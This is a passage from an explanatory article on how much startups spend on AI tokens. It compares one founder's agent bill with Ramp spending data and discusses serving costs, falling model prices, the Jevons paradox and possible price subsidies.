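However, a startup can stop using agents immediately, while hiring an engineer takes months and letting one go is slow and unpleasant. A founder who isn't sure the work will last can therefore reasonably pay somewhat more for tokens than for the equivalent salary.

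### What other companies pay

The best data on companies' AI spending come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Its AI Index uses payment records, so it measures what companies actually paid, unlike a usage dashboard. The sample covers more than 70,000 US businesses and billions of dollars of spending (Huxiu, *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元*, 2026). Ramp ranks companies by AI spending per employee. The July figures come from PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), and the October figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

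| Monthly AI spending per employee | Top 1% of companies | Top 10% | Median company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in June 2026 | $7,500 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July 2026 | $7,400 | about $650 | about $12 |
| October 2026 | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

Dhawan's bill comes to $2,000 for each of Turbo AI's 15 employees. That is about three times the July per-employee figure for the top 10% and about a quarter of that for the top 1%. Turbo AI's total must be higher, since it also pays for the models inside its product and Dhawan is unlikely to be the only person there using AI. If the company had matched the top 1% per employee in July, it would have paid $111,000, or about 13% of its revenue for the month.

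Spending as much on AI as the top 1% wouldn't prove that a company can afford it. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, describes that group as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Many of them can spend investors' money for years before they need a profit, but Turbo AI can't because it has no venture capital. Ramp's customers also aren't a random sample of businesses, and the index misses AI that employees pay for themselves. Ramp benefits from worries about AI costs because it sells tools for controlling expenses, but that is no reason to doubt the payment records.

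Slash cites a January 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG, in which companies planned to spend 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8% in 2025. A full year at Dhawan's rate would take about twice the 2026 share of Turbo AI's revenue, for one person's agents. But the survey is weaker evidence because it covers planned rather than actual spending and isn't specific to startups. Turbo AI also has unusually high revenue per employee, about $667,000 a year, so it can spend a lot per person before the total becomes a large share of revenue.

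### Costs that grow with customers

Turbo AI can cut its development spending whenever it needs the money. If it stopped all of that spending tomorrow, new features would arrive more slowly and bugs might take longer to fix, but students could still use their subscriptions to turn lectures into flashcards. A bill of $30,000 a month also becomes a smaller share of revenue as the company grows, falling from 3.6% at $10 million a year to 1.8% at $20 million.

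A company can't outgrow its serving cost in the same way. Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month uses $4 worth of tokens. That leaves $16 per customer for everything else, whether the company has a thousand customers or a million. If the company instead loses money on each customer, its losses increase as it grows.

Free users make this worse, and Turbo AI has a free version. If 800,000 of its roughly 8 million users were active each month and each used 10 cents' worth of tokens, the monthly bill would be $80,000, more than twice Dhawan's. The activity and usage figures are invented, but they show why a study app with millions of users might worry more about a few cents per lecture than about one founder's agents.

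Lindy, an AI startup with 25 people, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a cheaper Chinese alternative. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, expected the switch to save millions and called it "a matter of survival", Slash reports. "Traffic" here probably means customers using Lindy's product. If so, these were the costs of serving customers, and Lindy couldn't use fewer tokens without serving fewer of them, so it had to find a lower price.

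Across the companies in Ramp's data, most of the money still seems to go to development. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because support teams were running chatbots. The engineering figure may overstate development spending, because engineering teams may also pay for the models that run inside the product.

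### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given quality of AI is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill at different dates. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that cost $30,000 in July 2026 would cost about $2,300 a year later.

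The saving is less certain than that sum suggests. The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 5- to 10-fold, which would cut the $30,000 bill to between $3,000 and $6,000 after a year. It also cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths test and only 3.2-fold on another.

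Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A reader named Mira made a good objection in the comments on their article: finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and those costs probably fall much more slowly than the price of a correct answer.

A startup keeps the saving only if it doesn't spend it on a better model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at 2.5 times the per-token price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models. By November, the new GPT-6.2 Sol was on par with GPT-6 Astra in overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The table applies OpenAI's prices to the 100-call coding session that cost $8.43 on GPT-5.5.

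| Model | Date of the price | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | $8.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | $6.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $16.91 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8.85 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2.21 |

The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, and that OpenAI still charges 25% extra for storing text in the cache on GPT-6.2. A startup that moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would have paid $16.91 for this session instead of $6.76. One that waited two months for GPT-6.2 Sol would have paid $2.21 for a model with about the same overall score as Astra.

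The cheap model doesn't quite match GPT-6 Astra at coding. GPT-6.1 Sol came within 2 points of Astra on a separate index of coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol then scored 3 points lower, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about code. It is still a bargain, but a founder who spends mainly on coding agents should test it on real tasks before counting on an 85% saving.

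Total AI bills have risen mostly because agents use so many more tokens. Lazarus (2026), in *A former Apple engineer thinks AI infrastructure is built for the wrong future*, reports that companies' AI bills tripled while prices per token fell, and that agents use 50 to 500 times as many tokens as simple chat. Huxiu puts the cost of one interaction with a well-organised agent system at about $1.20 in 2026, compared with $0.04 for a simple workflow in 2023.

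### Is this the Jevons paradox?

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after the Watt steam engine made its use more efficient. In the version people apply to AI, buyers respond to a lower price by using so much more of a resource that their total spending rises. If the price halves, total spending rises only if use more than doubles.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called AI spending "Jevons paradox in action" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). Figures from the consultancy Bain fit this description. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the price of a token halved while the number used grew by 450%, to 5.5 times the earlier level. Spending therefore rose to 2.75 times what it had been.

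But the Jevons paradox requires lower prices to cause the extra use, and models also improved a great deal that year. Bain's analysts point to companies upgrading to newer models and giving agents harder tasks. A company that would have bought 5.5 times as many tokens even at the old price isn't an example of the paradox, because it was responding to better AI. A price cut on an unchanged model is a cleaner test. In summer 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, so spending on it would rise only if customers used more than five times as much of it as before.

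Later payment data fit the paradox less well. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the average price businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, from $1.15 to 68 cents. The drop came partly from price cuts and partly from customers choosing cheaper models. In August the top 1% of spenders reduced their spending per employee by nearly 10%, whereas under the paradox it should have risen.

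Total AI spending then recovered slightly, rising 1.65% in October while the average price fell another 21%, by Kharazian's figures. If token spending rose at the same rate as the total, companies used about 29% more tokens that month, slightly more than enough to offset the lower price. One month is too short to settle anything, but growth was much slower than in 2025, when spending nearly tripled.

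Token spending also seems to be flatlining among developers who buy through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Kedrosky (2026), who reports this in *Chart of the Day*, adds that the price elasticity of demand, or how strongly use responds to price, is approaching zero. These claims can't both be true for long while prices keep falling, because if use didn't respond to price at all, spending would fall as fast as prices. Flat spending means that use is still growing about as fast as prices are dropping.

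The paradox therefore fit the pattern of 2025 reasonably well, though causation wasn't proven, and it barely held by the end of 2026. It also need not hold for any single company. A student attends only so many lectures, so cheaper tokens should lower Turbo AI's serving cost unless it adds features that use more of them. Development has no such limit, because a founder can always think of another task for an agent. Falling prices will reduce a bill like Dhawan's only if he doesn't give agents enough extra work to offset the savings.

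### If the prices are subsidised

A startup that counts on tokens getting cheaper may struggle to pay its bills if providers are selling below cost to win customers and later raise their prices. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argues that investors have funded part of the fall in prices, since AI companies have been able to run large losses. The worry is most reasonable for flat subscriptions, which can supply tokens for a small fraction of the metered price.

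Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly total combines the cost of answering customers with the cost of training new models and doing research. A provider can make money on every token it sells and still lose money overall because it is building the next model.

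Token prices have risen at times. Lazarus reports that Neil Movva, who founded the AI infrastructure company Sail Research, said in June that prices had been flat or rising for six months and that demand was outgrowing supply. Movva sells cheaper computing for agents, so high prices elsewhere help Sail. Ramp's data partly support his claim, since the average price did not peak until March, but it was falling by the time he spoke. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra at a high price, but its successor, released two months later, cost 20% less for new input and output and 60% less for cached input, which makes up most of a coding agent's tokens.

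A subsidy also can't explain much of a 13-fold fall in prices every year. If providers charged half of what tokens cost them, prices would be only two times lower than without the subsidy. To produce the whole decline, the subsidy would have to become much deeper each year, and no investor could pay for that for long. Some of the saving is clearly technical. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing now does about 75% more of this work. Movva claims that Sail's customers often get costs 3 to 10 times lower by accepting slower answers, whereas Dhawan was paying for faster ones.

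Competition makes a general price rise difficult. Customers can switch, as Lindy did, though only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models in September. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI gained ground quickly in October, and Kharazian expects three-way competition to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Roytburg describes a brutal price war among Chinese providers, so the cheap alternatives may be subsidised too. If several providers ran short of money at once, they could all raise prices, and switching would save customers less.

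Without knowing who is right, a startup can plan what it would do if token prices doubled. Development spending of $30,000 a month would become $60,000, or 7.2% of revenue at $10 million a year, and the founders could cut it back the same day. Serving a subscriber who uses $4 worth of tokens a month would cost $8. With 50,000 such subscribers, the company would spend another $200,000 a month. To recover that, it would have to raise its own prices, limit what students can do or move to a cheaper model.
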